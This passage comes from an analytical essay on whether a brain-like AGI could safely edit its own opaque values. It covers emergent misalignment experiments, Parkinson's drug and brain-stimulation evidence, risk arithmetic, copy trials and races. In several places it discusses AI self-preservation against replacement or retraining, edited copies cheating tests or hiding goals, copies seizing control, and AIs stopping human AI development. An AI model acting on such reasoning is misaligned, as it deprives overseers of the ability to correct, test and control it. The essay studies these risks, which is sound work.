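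Other edits only partly succeeded. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) misaligned a model with risky financial advice, which also made it less honest, and then steered it towards honesty. The model became more honest than it had been originally, but its rate of misaligned answers fell only from about 41 per cent to between 21 and 24 per cent.

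Instructing a model to behave differently may work better than altering its internals. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared such instructions with steering. In the two models tested, no steering method was more effective than instruction without also causing more side effects, and stronger steering generally caused more of them. Similarly, an AGI ashamed of its envy might do better to resolve to act kindly than to edit the envy away, if it could keep the resolution.

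### Gambling as a side effect of a Parkinson's drug

Parkinson's disease damages a dopamine system that the brain uses to control movement. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, to help patients move. The drugs also stimulate receptors in the mesolimbic pathways, which are involved in reward. Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira (2026), in *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease*, link this stimulation to impulse control disorders, namely pathological gambling, hypersexuality, compulsive shopping and binge eating.

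*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reports signs of impulse control disorder in 15.4 per cent of 253 patients in Luxembourg who were taking the drugs and 6.9 per cent of 217 who were not. If the drugs caused the whole difference, they produced about one extra case for every 12 people who took them. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study, reports rates of 12.7 per cent among 613 patients and 1.6 per cent among 179 people without Parkinson's disease. The risk rose with the dose of dopamine agonists.

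Estimates of how common impulse control disorders are among Parkinson's patients vary widely. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease patients in Shanghai* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) found a disorder in nine of 217 patients, whereas the Brazilian study *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* found symptoms in 42 of 90. The Shanghai team had a specialist confirm each possible case, while the Brazilian team counted symptoms on a screening questionnaire, which probably explains part of the gap. None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, so patients who took them may have differed in other ways. But *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases* (Beccuti, Guaraldi and colleagues, 2020) found more symptoms in people taking the same kind of drug for hormonal conditions, so Parkinson's disease alone probably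 doesn't explain the symptoms.

The formula for the AGI's learned scores suggests how a drug for movement problems could make someone gamble. On one common theory, dopamine carries something like the bracketed term, the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. In a very crude model, the drug adds 0.2 to that term every time. The score for an activity that leads to nothing else of value then settles at its average reward plus 0.2. Without the drug, a bet that loses 0.1 on average would score −0.1, and the person would avoid it. On the drug it scores 0.1, so they start to seek it out. They would still avoid an activity with an average reward of −0.5, because it would score −0.3.

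In this model, the drug pushes people to do things that already nearly tempted them. The Spanish study fits this, since patients with a disorder were more likely to have had one before. The side effect would therefore depend on each person's learned scores, which nobody can work out from the drug's chemistry. Doctors can use the dose and the patient's history to predict who is at higher risk, but not which patient will start to gamble. In Luxembourg, about 85 per cent of those on the drugs showed no sign of a disorder.

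Patients can often describe such behaviour when asked. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that about 45 per cent reported at least one impulse control behaviour, though they may not have connected it with their medicine. A new urge to gamble is also relatively easy to notice because it conflicts with other things a person cares about, such as their savings. An edit that also changed the AGI's other values to match would produce no such conflict.

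Most of the behaviours in the survey were less common among people who had stopped taking the drugs than among those still taking them. This suggests that the behaviours are often reversible, although the survey compared different people rather than following the same people over time. The Hong Kong study *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson’s Disease* describes reducing or stopping the drug as the main treatment. It warns that this can cause withdrawal symptoms and make movement worse, so patients may have to give up the drug's benefit to get rid of its side effect.

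### Whether brain stimulation changes personality

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a current to a chosen part of the brain. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* compares 40 patients before the operation and after three months of stimulation. The patients' answers to questionnaires showed less persistence, and their relatives reported that they thought ahead less before acting. But doctors had also reduced the patients' dopamine medication over the same period, so the stimulation may not have caused the changes.

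The wider evidence on whether deep brain stimulation changes personality is mixed. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) reviewed questionnaires, interviews and other kinds of study, and criticised the lack of randomised trials. They later published a fuller table in *Corrigendum* (2023), which lists four studies of novelty-seeking. Two found no association with stimulation. One found a decrease in some results and no association in others, and one found an increase in some results and no association in others.

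Gilbert and colleagues have questioned whether there is enough evidence to support ethical worries about personality change from deep brain stimulation. In reply, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* that the trials Gilbert's team called for may be unable to show whether stimulation directly causes such changes. For instance, if stimulation made some patients bolder and others more cautious, the average could hide both changes. An AGI that tested an edit on many copies of itself would need to check each copy as well as the average.

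Patients do not always recognise how brain stimulation has changed them. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30 per cent of the researchers raised unwanted effects on personality or identity, including mania in people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Cases could be especially difficult when patients did not understand or admit that their mental state was harming them. Doctors can turn off the current, but a comparison made after three months of stimulation cannot show whether the old personality would then return.

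A change in personality can also be part of what the patient wanted. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* calls the ethical worries largely speculative and argues that such changes may be integral to recovery from the disorder. Once the obsessive thoughts recede, patients may be freer to act as they wish.

### From language models and patients to a brain-like AGI

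Byrnes warns against extrapolating from language models to brain-like AGI, so the relevance of emergent misalignment depends partly on its cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Vetter and colleagues traced the features responsible to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. If this explanation is right, we can learn little from the experiments about brain-like AGI, which might know a great deal about villains but would get its values from its own rewards, not from characters it had learned to imitate.

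Li and colleagues reject the explanation that fine-tuning switches a model to a new character. Fine-tuned models gave harmful answers more often to questions close to the training data, but models prompted to play an evil character did not. They conclude that the effects of fine-tuning spread to whatever resembles the training examples. A brain-like AGI's value function would also score new thoughts by their resemblance to old ones. If Li and colleagues are right, the AGI has more reason to expect similar side effects from editing itself, and should look for them first in thoughts that resemble those the edit targets.

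Of the language-model cases, the o3-mini experiment is the closest to an AGI deleting a social drive, because it changed a reward and then let the model learn from it. But the experiment added a reward for doing badly, whereas the AGI would only remove a reward. The model had also learned from human text before the reinforcement learning, so the result could still depend on imitation.

The medical cases involve real brains and a real reward system, but the interventions are much cruder than deleting a line of code. A dopamine agonist affects many kinds of reward at once, so taking one is more like slightly raising all of an AGI's rewards than like removing a single drive. The patients were also ill, and they could not inspect their learned values or try the treatment on copies of themselves. An AGI could run a hundred copies with the edit and a hundred without it, which would separate the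 effect of the edit from ordinary value drift.

The evidence therefore supports premise 3 as a claim about what may happen. It does not show that most edits cause large or unpredictable changes in values, and it does little to establish how likely such changes would be if an AGI deleted a drive. Premise 2 also looks too strong if it means that an AGI could learn nothing useful from its own parameters, since researchers have used models' internal activity to forecast some side effects and detect others early.

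## Whether the risk of a bad edit outweighs the gain

An edit that might corrupt an AGI's values could still be worth making, just as a risky operation can be worth having. Premise 4 is that, by the AGI's present values, the expected loss from such a change is greater than the expected gain from the edit. Let g be the gain if the AGI's values survive, L the net loss if they do not, and p the probability that they do not. The edit pays on average if:

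(1 − p) × g − p × L > 0

Rearranging this gives the highest risk worth taking:

p < g / (g + L)

Suppose the AGI is considering deleting its approval drive so that it can work with fewer distractions, an improvement it values at 1. It fears that the edit might also destroy its concern for Ana's welfare, which it would count as a loss of 99. The edit is then worth making only if the risk of that loss is below 1 per cent. Its average value is 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.5 at a risk of 0.5 per cent, and 0.98 − 1.98 = −1 at a risk of 2 per cent. If the AGI stood to lose only its enjoyment of compliments, and valued that at 1, the edit would be worth making at any risk below 50 per cent.

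Opacity makes p hard to estimate, but it does not make p high. This uncertainty matters most when the limit is low. An AGI that could only narrow p down to between 0.1 and 10 per cent could decide whether to make the edit if its limit were 50 per cent, but not if its limit were 1 per cent.

The limit also depends on the AGI's attitude to risk. A reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests training AIs to be averse to risk, so that they prefer a small guaranteed reward to a plausible chance of taking over. Such an AGI might see little value in most improvements compared with a serious loss, which would put its limit well below 1 per cent. Byrnes replies that an AI so eager for a small, certain reward would also accept a later catastrophe to get it. Such an AI might therefore make an edit for an immediate benefit and give too little weight to the edit's possible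 later effects.

### A hundred edits

An AGI that could edit itself would probably do so more than once. If it made a hundred edits, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of corrupting its values, the chance of none corrupting its values would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, it would have to limit the risk of each edit to about one in ten thousand.

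The AGI would also have more to lose after each success. Suppose every successful edit adds 1 to what it has, and a later corruption would wipe out everything, including those gains. After a hundred successes, L has risen from 99 to 199 and the limit has fallen to 0.5 per cent. An AGI that kept using the limit calculated for its first edit would take too many risks.

Real edits would not be independent. If the AGI planned all hundred using the same theory of how it learns, they might all be safe or all fail, and in the extreme case the chance of all being safe would stay at 99 per cent. But one bad edit could also lead to others. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when a system revises its self-improvement mechanism, the new mechanism may accept changes that the old one would have rejected. Similarly, an edit that made the AGI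 care a little less about Ana would also make it care a little less about what the next edit might do to her.

### Trials on copies

So far, the AGI has adopted each edit without testing it. Suppose instead that it tries an edit on a copy of itself first. The edit has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting its values, ten times the limit, but the AGI's tests catch 95 per cent of corruptions before it adopts anything. If it discards the edits that fail and the trials cost nothing, the edit is worth:

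0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 99 = 0.9 − 0.495 = 0.405

Without the tests, the same edit would be worth −9. Testing helps because an edit that passes has only about a 0.55 per cent chance of being corrupt, which is below the limit. The AGI now has good reason to make the edit, even though it has not decoded any of its parameters and its values are as opaque as before.

With these numbers, the AGI breaks even only if the tests catch about 91 per cent of corruptions. The tests could also raise false alarms. If these led the AGI to reject one safe edit in five, the expected value would fall to 0.225.

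The AGI could put an edited copy and an unedited copy through the same situations and compare their choices. To be 95 per cent confident that the two would choose differently in fewer than one situation in a hundred, it would need to test about 300 randomly chosen situations and find no difference. Testing 300 identical copies in the same situation would not be a substitute, because they would probably all behave alike.

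Nobody knows whether an AGI's tests could catch 95 per cent of corruptions. Some changes would appear only after the trial ended, like the loss of interest in other people that began after the seventh update in the invented example. Suppose half of all corruptions are delayed and the tests catch 95 per cent of the rest. The tests then catch 47.5 per cent overall, and the edit is worth about −4.3. The AGI could run longer trials, but that would delay the benefit. It also couldn't expose the copy to discoveries that nobody had made yet, however fast the copy ran.

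*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how an edit can immediately improve an agent's performance but weaken its ability to learn from later feedback. If that ability weakens enough, the agent can no longer generalise from a correction. This damage would be especially hard to test for, because an edited copy might pass every test of its present values but be unable to recover if those values later went wrong. The argument is theoretical, so it gives little idea of how often this would happen.

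A copy might also cheat on the tests. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes the "usual agent debugging loop", in which developers train an agent, watch what it does and, if they don't like the result, switch it off, change something and try again. He expects this to fail once agents can plan around being switched off, because an agent with the wrong goals could hide them. An AGI testing edits on copies of itself would be in the same position as those developers. A copy whose values had changed would probably want to keep the new ones, for the same reason that the original wanted to keep its own, and it would remember how the original had designed the tests.

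The AGI could decide to delete every trial copy, whatever the result, and redo the edit if the copy passed. Cheating would then not save the copy, but a copy that wanted its new values to spread would still have a reason to get the edit approved. A copy that had lost interest in Ana without gaining any new ambition would have little reason to cheat. Tests may therefore be more reliable for an edit that removes a drive than for one that adds or strengthens one.

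### Who decides whether to go back

A backup makes a bad edit less harmful. If the AGI could restore its old self after noticing a problem, the harm would be limited to whatever happened in the meantime. If the backup reduced L from 99 to 9, the limit on acceptable risk would rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

Salib objected that an AI with changed goals would not want to restore a backup. This is a serious problem if the AGI edits itself in place and keeps the backup in its own files. If the edit made it worse at tax law, it would still want to help Ana and would restore the backup, but if the edit made it indifferent to her, it would see no reason to. The backup would then protect against losing abilities but not values, so L would stay close to 99.

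The unedited AGI could instead keep control. It could edit a copy, give the copy its daily work, check on it every month, and switch it off at any time. The copy may object to being switched off, but the original doesn't need its consent. Salib's reply therefore doesn't apply to this arrangement as long as the original can recognise a bad change and act on it.

An edited copy that had become much more capable might trick the original or take control from it. This danger is serious if the edit was meant to increase intelligence, but smaller if the edit only removed envy. The original might also hold back a copy that had changed for the better, although this would not be a mistake by the original's own values.

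A brain-like AGI keeps learning for as long as it runs, so if the original stays on to supervise the edited copy, its own values may drift. If it is switched off between checks, its values stay the same, but its knowledge goes out of date and it may misunderstand what the edited copy is doing. It could reduce both problems by keeping several paused, unedited copies of itself and waking a new one for each check, with time to read about what has happened since it was paused.

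The AGI could also break an edit into small steps, but this reduces the total risk only if it checks its values between steps and is prepared to stop. If each step weakened its concern for Ana by 2 per cent, an AGI that compared itself only with the previous version might dismiss every change as too small to matter. After fifty steps, it would have about 36 per cent of its original concern. A paused copy from before the first step would give it a fixed standard for comparison.

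In *Notes*, Byrnes discusses a similar worry in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist imagines an AGI that wants to maximise pleasure but also respects social norms, and that gradually and unintentionally shifts those norms until they permit what it wants. The optimist answers that the AGI would notice the pattern and object to it, because its respect for norms need not be short-sighted. The optimist adds that human culture drifts with little forethought because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful AGI could plan ahead. Byrnes partly agrees with the optimist, and thinks the problem is avoidable in principle. But norms are at least partly visible in what people say and do, and an AGI would find it harder to notice a similar drift in values that it could not read.

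### The risk of doing nothing

A brain-like AGI's values would probably change even if it never edited itself because, as Byrnes points out, the learning that produced them would continue. All these calculations assume that its values would stay the same without an edit.

Suppose that ordinary learning has a 2 per cent chance of destroying the AGI's concern for Ana over some period, and that an edit to its learning rules would stop the drift but has a 1 per cent chance of doing the same damage. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.02 × 99 = 1.98. The edit has an expected loss of 0.99, so it is the better choice even if it brings no other benefit. If q is the risk of doing nothing, an edit that removes that risk is worth making when:

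p < (g + q × L) / (g + L)

With g at 1, L at 99 and q at 2 per cent, the limit rises from 1 per cent to 2.98 per cent.

In this situation, opacity is a reason to edit. An AGI that could read its values could keep learning and step in if it saw its concern for Ana fading. If it can't read them, it may not notice the drift until it no longer minds, so it has more reason to prevent it. This applies only to edits that reduce drift, though. Deleting envy would leave the AGI's values drifting as before, so the 2 per cent risk would not change.

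The AGI might also be able to estimate q better than p. It would have records of its own choices over years of ordinary learning, but perhaps no experience of changing its learning rules. If it had stayed loyal to Ana for a long time, it might reasonably prefer the familiar risk to one it could only guess at.

Current AI systems can drift without editing themselves. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports tests of three language models working as programmers under instructions that conflicted with other values. The models readily broke instructions that opposed strongly held values, such as security and privacy, but were more resistant to pressure to give up those values. They tended to break more instructions as a session went on, particularly when comments encouraged it. If a brain-like AGI drifted similarly, its strongest values might be relatively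 safe. But one model also drifted away from privacy, and the models were drifting from instructions rather than relearning their values, so the experiment is weak evidence about the size of q.

Stopping the drift would also have drawbacks. Byrnes uses the term "value drift dilemma" for the choice between leaving an AGI's values free to change and locking them in. He says both options feel unacceptable to him, and that he kept rejecting one and then the other until he seemed to have shown that no solution existed. He now regards the dilemma as a fact of life that people would face even if AGI were impossible.

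An AGI deciding whether to stop its own drift would face the same dilemma. It could set the learning rate of its value function to zero, but its world model would keep changing, and its fixed scores might come to mean something different. The 1 per cent risk estimate might therefore be accurate for the first month and much too low for the tenth year. The edit would also remove the AGI's ability to learn from its mistakes. If the AGI valued that ability, it would have to count its loss against the edit.

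It could instead use the paused copies to guard against drift. Once a year, it could wake a copy from before the period of learning, ask it to examine the current version's choices, and let that copy restore the older values if it found them badly changed. This would limit drift without requiring the AGI to edit values it can't interpret, though it would still have to trust an old copy to judge new situations.

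How much drift matters also depends on what the AGI wants. Byrnes hopes that a mature AGI would understand and endorse the process by which its values change, in which case it would not see every change as a loss. He thinks his proposed designs, if they worked at all, would keep working even if the AGI could modify itself, but admits he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

### Whether small errors grow

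The theorem of Everitt and colleagues, described earlier, concerns an agent that always chooses the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found that when an agent falls slightly short of this, what happens depends on how it falls short.

They first considered an agent that optimises imperfectly. Its choices are always within a small amount ε of the best possible total, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step. Suppose it installs a policy that will lose δ at step t. From the first step, that loss looks like only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ, so the agent may accept it as long as:

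γᵗ⁻¹ × δ ≤ ε

The loss at step t can therefore be as large as ε / γᵗ⁻¹, which grows exponentially until it reaches the most the agent could lose. For example, if each step is worth at most 1 and γ is 0.9, the total discounted value of the agent's future is at most 10. If ε is 0.1, the agent could lose about 0.29 after ten steps, 0.82 after twenty, and the full 10 after forty-four.

The other agents optimise perfectly but have limited knowledge. If such an agent's utility function is wrong by up to 0.1 at each step, it can lose up to 2 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 out of 10. This loss is larger at first but does not grow with further edits, because the agent never installs a policy that looks worse according to its almost correct knowledge. Mistakes about the world, or about how much to discount the future, do not compound either.

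These figures are upper limits on the damage, so most agents might do much better. In the model, the agent can also change itself in any way at any time, and people cannot correct it.

Opacity about the effects of an edit is closer to imperfect optimisation, the kind of error that can compound, than to limited knowledge, even though the AGI lacks information about itself. In this model, agents with limited knowledge know which policy they are installing but are wrong about other things. An AGI making an opaque edit might mean to install a policy that preserves its care for Ana and instead install one that does not, and it would then use that policy to choose the next edit. Not knowing its own values would be less serious in itself, because the AGI would still act on them.

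The comparison is inexact, because no agent in the model is uncertain about what its edits do. The result also gives an AGI a reason for caution only if the AGI cares more about the distant future than its ordinary planning reflects. The imperfect agent accepts a large later loss because it discounts the future so heavily that the loss looks no bigger than ε at the start. Such an agent would have no reason to worry about its own edits, although people who cared about the distant future would.

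Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew its own limitations would be more reluctant to modify itself. They note that this knowledge might not help, because the agent would reason about its errors with the same error-prone mind. For example, an AGI might estimate p at 0.5 per cent when it was really 5 per cent, and so make an edit worth −4. If it chose the edit that looked safest out of many, it would also tend to pick one whose risk it had underestimated.

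Their results also support keeping a backup. In their model, switching from the current policy to the original one loses at most ε and can recover far more. But the original policy in the model can take account of everything that has happened since the agent last used it, whereas a real backup would lack that information until someone updated it.

A more hopeful argument is that each edit might change an AGI's values less than the one before. Suppose the AGI's goal includes improving that goal in keeping with its spirit, and every improved version contains the same instruction. The successive goals may then converge, like the stages of drawing a Koch snowflake, a fractal whose first few stages look quite different but whose hundredth is almost the same as the ninety-ninth. If the first edit changed the AGI's values by 10 per cent and each later edit changed them half as much as the one before,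 the total change would never exceed 20 per cent.

The mathematics behind this argument is only a sketch, and its main step, that the goals would converge, is a conjecture. Even if they do converge, the argument is reassuring only about edits made after the AGI has already changed itself many times. It gives no reason to expect early changes to be small, and deleting a first drive would be an early change. The AGI would also need to know whether a new version kept to the spirit of its values, which opacity makes hard to tell.

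Even if repeated edits converge, they may not preserve the original values. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents given written values, such as openness or conservation, worked on a set of problems, and some could revise those values as they went. The average final scores were spread three times as widely when the values were fixed as when the agents could revise them. In a preliminary reading, the revised values had become longer and more specific to the task. The agents may have become more alike by adapting to the same problems rather than by preserving their original values.

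Revising their values did not help the agents much either. Final scores improved for those that began with conservation, fell for those that began with openness, and showed no detectable change for the rest. These agents could read the values they were changing, so the experiment does not test the effect of opacity, but it is weak evidence that an AGI should not assume g is large. According to the *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement* survey, it is an open question how stable goals would be over long sequences of updates in systems based on language models.

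### Rivals, deadlines and threats

If a bad edit would lose an AGI 99 units of value, the AGI might accept a 1 per cent risk of one to gain 1 unit, a 10 per cent risk to gain 11, and a 50 per cent risk to gain 99. Competition could increase the gain from an edit without making the AGI's values any less opaque. If a rival with no concern for its clients' welfare were taking Ana's business, the AGI might come to see its own scruples as a disadvantage.

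In *Notes*, Byrnes assumes that once one group builds a brain-like AGI, others will follow within a year or two, and quite possibly within months. He argues in *The technical alignment problem* that a cautious company whose AGI had no preferences about the future would be "hopelessly outcompeted" by a less careful one. An AGI that refused every risky improvement could likewise be outcompeted by rivals that accepted them.

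Salib argues that AIs could escape such races more easily than people, partly because an AI dealing with an exact copy of itself could work out what the copy would do. This would be less useful to brain-like AGIs, because two copies would start to differ as soon as they learned different things, and editing one would add to the difference.

A threat can make an edit attractive even if the AGI doesn't want the change for its own sake. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Ana's firm will replace the AGI unless it becomes less distracted, and the AGI regards being replaced as a loss of 99 because nobody else would look after her. If the edit would remove that threat, q is 30 per cent, and since g is 0, the highest acceptable risk is also 30 per cent. If the replacement would also care about Ana, the AGI has less to lose by being replaced and so less reason to risk the edit. An AGI that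 expected its developers to retrain it, with a 20 per cent chance of losing what it cared about, might prefer to edit itself with a 5 per cent chance of that loss if doing so would satisfy them.

A deadline could raise the gain from the edit, g, but leave less time for testing. In the earlier example, the AGI's tests caught 95 per cent of corruptions and the edit was worth 0.405. If shorter tests caught only 80 per cent, the edit would be worth 0.9 × g − 1.98. That is −0.18 if the gain doubled to 2, and 0.72 if it tripled to 3. An AGI that foresaw such a deadline would do better to start testing before it knew whether it would need the edit.

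## Whether people and present AI systems hold back from changes they do not understand

According to premise 5, an AGI with good reason to hold back from an edit will see that reason and act on it. This would be false if an AGI could correctly judge that an edit was not worth the risk and make it anyway. Nobody can test this on a brain-like AGI yet, but people take drugs that act on their minds, companies build AI systems that they cannot fully interpret, and researchers have let language models rewrite their own instructions. Such a case counts against premise 5 only if someone went ahead with a change they thought too risky by their own values. If they thought the risk worth taking, premise 4 was false for them, and the case does not test premise 5.

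### Traits people want to keep

People seem most protective of the traits they think make them who they are. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) ran four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive traits. The review *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* describes one of these, in which 357 people answered questions online about 19 traits. Carter (2015) reports in *Putting a Price on Empathy* that the participants considered empathy and kindness the most fundamental to their identity. Only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness, the lowest figures for any trait. They were more willing to improve abilities such as memory.

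An AGI with the same attitude would be more willing to edit its arithmetic than its concern for Ana. The opacity argument predicts this, but people with no worries about side effects could have given the same answers.

A later survey, *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair* (Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues, 2018), removed that worry by asking 894 people about an imaginary brain stimulation device that could improve one ability at a time without side effects. About half decided whether to use it on themselves, and the rest whether to use it on other people. Overall, they were as willing to alter traits central to identity, such as kindness, as peripheral ones, such as reflexes.

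The average combines two opposite tendencies, which is why this looks like a failure to replicate the earlier result. The published coefficients imply that, on a scale from 1 to 5, people deciding for themselves were about 0.17 points less willing to alter central traits than peripheral ones, while people deciding for others were about 0.18 points more willing. The reluctance is small, but it persists in the group that matters for self-editing. Fear of unforeseen effects cannot explain it unless the respondents disbelieved the description.

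Many people may simply not want to be kinder. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, 800 people reported how much they wanted to change each of their traits, and 958 people who knew them well reported how much they wanted those traits to change. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness, even after the researchers accounted for how much of each trait people already had. The questions were about wanting to change, not about taking a drug, so distrust of the method of change can't explain the answers.

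*What's In It for Me?* used studies of people in Britain to compare several explanations for why people leave their moral traits alone. One resembles premise 3: moral traits are causally central, so changing them would change much else. The results ruled out both this and the idea that moral traits seem harder to change. Instead, people saw fewer faults in their moral traits and expected other improvements to do more for their happiness and goals. In the terms of premise 4, they held back mainly because g was small, not because they feared that p was large.

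People are not wholly indifferent to how they might change. *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral* asked 1,818 people to name one change that would make them more moral, and the most common answer was more compassion, though the question did ask for a moral change. *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* reports that people were less willing to augment their thinking than their movement, and that some mentioned concerns about manipulation, risk and loss of autonomy.

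One of Riis and colleagues' findings bears more directly on premise 5. They varied the advertising slogan for a drug that would make people more comfortable in company. When the slogan presented the drug as enabling the person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested and no longer preferred drugs for less fundamental traits, even though a slogan doesn't make a drug any safer. Carter doubts that such a slogan would work as well for kindness, because people consider social comfort much less fundamental than kindness.

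A brain-like AGI might be influenced in the same way. "Delete my wish for Ana's approval" and "get my concentration back" could describe the same edit, and if the AGI rated the second description highly, it might overlook a good reason for caution.

### Drugs people take without knowing how they work

Many people take antidepressants, although researchers still disagree about how the drugs relieve depression. Others take psychedelics hoping to see the world differently. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* discusses combining psychedelics with psychotherapy or spiritual practice to help people become more moral. People who did this would be using a poorly understood drug to change their values on purpose.

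This does not show that people ignore danger. A patient whose doctor has prescribed the same antidepressant to hundreds of people has a rough idea of p, and someone thinking of taking up smoking can foresee addiction. In *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness*, a survey of 2,877 students in Germany, 65.3 per cent flatly refused to take drugs to improve their mental abilities. Willingness rose with the size and likelihood of the benefit and fell with the likelihood of side effects, which roughly fits premise 4.

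It also rose when the students were told to imagine that many of their peers took the drugs. Other users' experience might have reassured them, or they might have feared falling behind. People elsewhere may be less easily swayed. In the Japanese survey *A Cross-Sectional Study of Attitudes toward Willingness to Use Enhancement Technologies*, only 20 to 30 per cent of people were willing to use such technologies, and about 80 per cent kept the same attitude whatever others did. The first AGI to delete a social drive, like the first person to take a new drug, would have no earlier user's experience to reassure it.

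People in distress have more to gain from altering their minds. Someone with severe depression, for example, may not care to preserve their present state of mind. Medaglia and colleagues found that people were about 0.4 points more willing to repair an ability lost through injury than to enhance a healthy one. But distress does not always make people more willing to intervene. *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology* found that people under more stress were more willing to use brain stimulation for enhancement but slightly less willing to use it for treatment.

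Reversibility matters too, since patients can usually stop taking a drug, and sometimes have to because of the side effects described earlier. But reversibility cannot explain every case, because a person who takes a psychedelic to become more compassionate wants the change to outlast the drug.

Someone could therefore refuse a pill that would make them kinder and accept one for depression without being inconsistent. They may want relief from depression, not want to be kinder, and know that other people have taken the antidepressant safely. An AGI could likewise delete its envy immediately and leave its concern for Ana alone.

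Some evidence suggests that people do not always choose according to their judgements about a change. Medaglia and colleagues' respondents thought it slightly more acceptable to alter themselves than to alter others, yet were more willing to alter others. Riis and colleagues found that people's moral view of an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. However, these were moral judgements about imaginary products, while premise 5 concerns an agent's judgement of what it stands to lose.

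### Developers who know the danger

AI developers look like a better counterexample, because they keep building systems that many of them consider dangerous. Salib cites a 2022 survey in which more than half of the machine-learning experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would fail to control AI, causing extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Laboratories still train systems that they cannot fully interpret.

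If an arms race is driving them, as Salib suggests, they may not be acting against their own judgement. But he adds in a footnote that the situation may really be a stag hunt, where hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, and anyone who doubts the others does better hunting a hare alone.

To see the difference, suppose two developers each get 4 if both stop and 1 if both continue. If only one continues, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A developer who thinks the other will stop with probability s expects:

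Stop: 4 × s

Continue: 3 × s + 1 × (1 − s) = 1 + 2 × s

Stopping is the better choice if s, the probability the developer gives to its rival stopping, is above one half. If s is 0.3, stopping is worth 1.2 and continuing 1.6, so the developer continues, although both would be better off if both stopped. In a classic arms race, a developer that continues alone might get 5 instead of 3. Continuing would then be worth 1 + 4 × s, which is more than the 4 × s from stopping, however much the developer trusts its rival.

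In either game, continuing can be consistent with premise 5. A developer could also use the race as an excuse for something it wanted to do anyway, and an outsider who saw only that it continued could not tell whether it had. In a company, the people who understand the danger best may also not be the ones who decide, a gap that would not exist in the same form inside a single AGI.

Salib hopes that AIs would coordinate better than people, partly because there would be few of them at first. In the stag hunt, coordination can get harder as the number of players grows. Suppose everyone has to stop for anyone to get the 4, the other payoffs stay the same, and each of the others independently has a 90 per cent chance of stopping. With one other AI, s is 0.9 and stopping is clearly better. With seven others, the chance that all of them stop is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, and continuing is better.

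Salib acknowledges that people would probably keep making new AIs, so the first few might soon be joined by many more. He suggests that the first AIs might therefore try to stop people from improving AI as well, because a more capable AI could have hostile goals and because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. This would require far more coordination than an agreement among AIs not to modify themselves, and it would itself be dangerous for people.

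### What language models say about being changed

Salib argues that any AI able to improve itself deliberately would recognise the risk of doing so. It would need to be good at machine learning, but it would also need to know that it has goals and that a changed version might have others, which is all it needs to recognise the risk. This is plausible for the risk in general, but an AGI could understand the general argument and still not think to apply it to a one-line edit that looked like routine maintenance.

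Researchers can ask language models directly whether they would accept a change to their goals. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes examples of such questions. One is about a new core goal exactly as helpful and as dangerous as the model's present one, and another is about a change that brings improvements and nothing bad. Because both questions state the effect of the change, they can measure how attached the model is to its present goal, but not how it would respond to an edit with unknown effects. Some versions also include an instruction and five sample answers that favour consent. These additions suit a study of steering, but the answers they produce show little about what the model would otherwise choose.

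Training can also shape a model's answers. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that in pilot tests, most of the commercial models refused to take part as much as 80 to 100 per cent of the time. The paper attributes this to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional or introspective terms. It also points out that if developers trained a model always to affirm that it was suffering, its reports would be no evidence of suffering. Likewise, a model trained always to welcome correction would agree to a change in its goals whether or not it had reason to be wary.

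Hao and Ho (2026) show in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* that a little training can alter such answers. They fine-tuned five open models on one set of 1,200 short dialogues at a time. Depending on the set, the dialogues described "I" as the model's parameters, its preferences, its goal, its running process or the whole family of models it belonged to. The dialogues expressed no wishes and recommended no actions.

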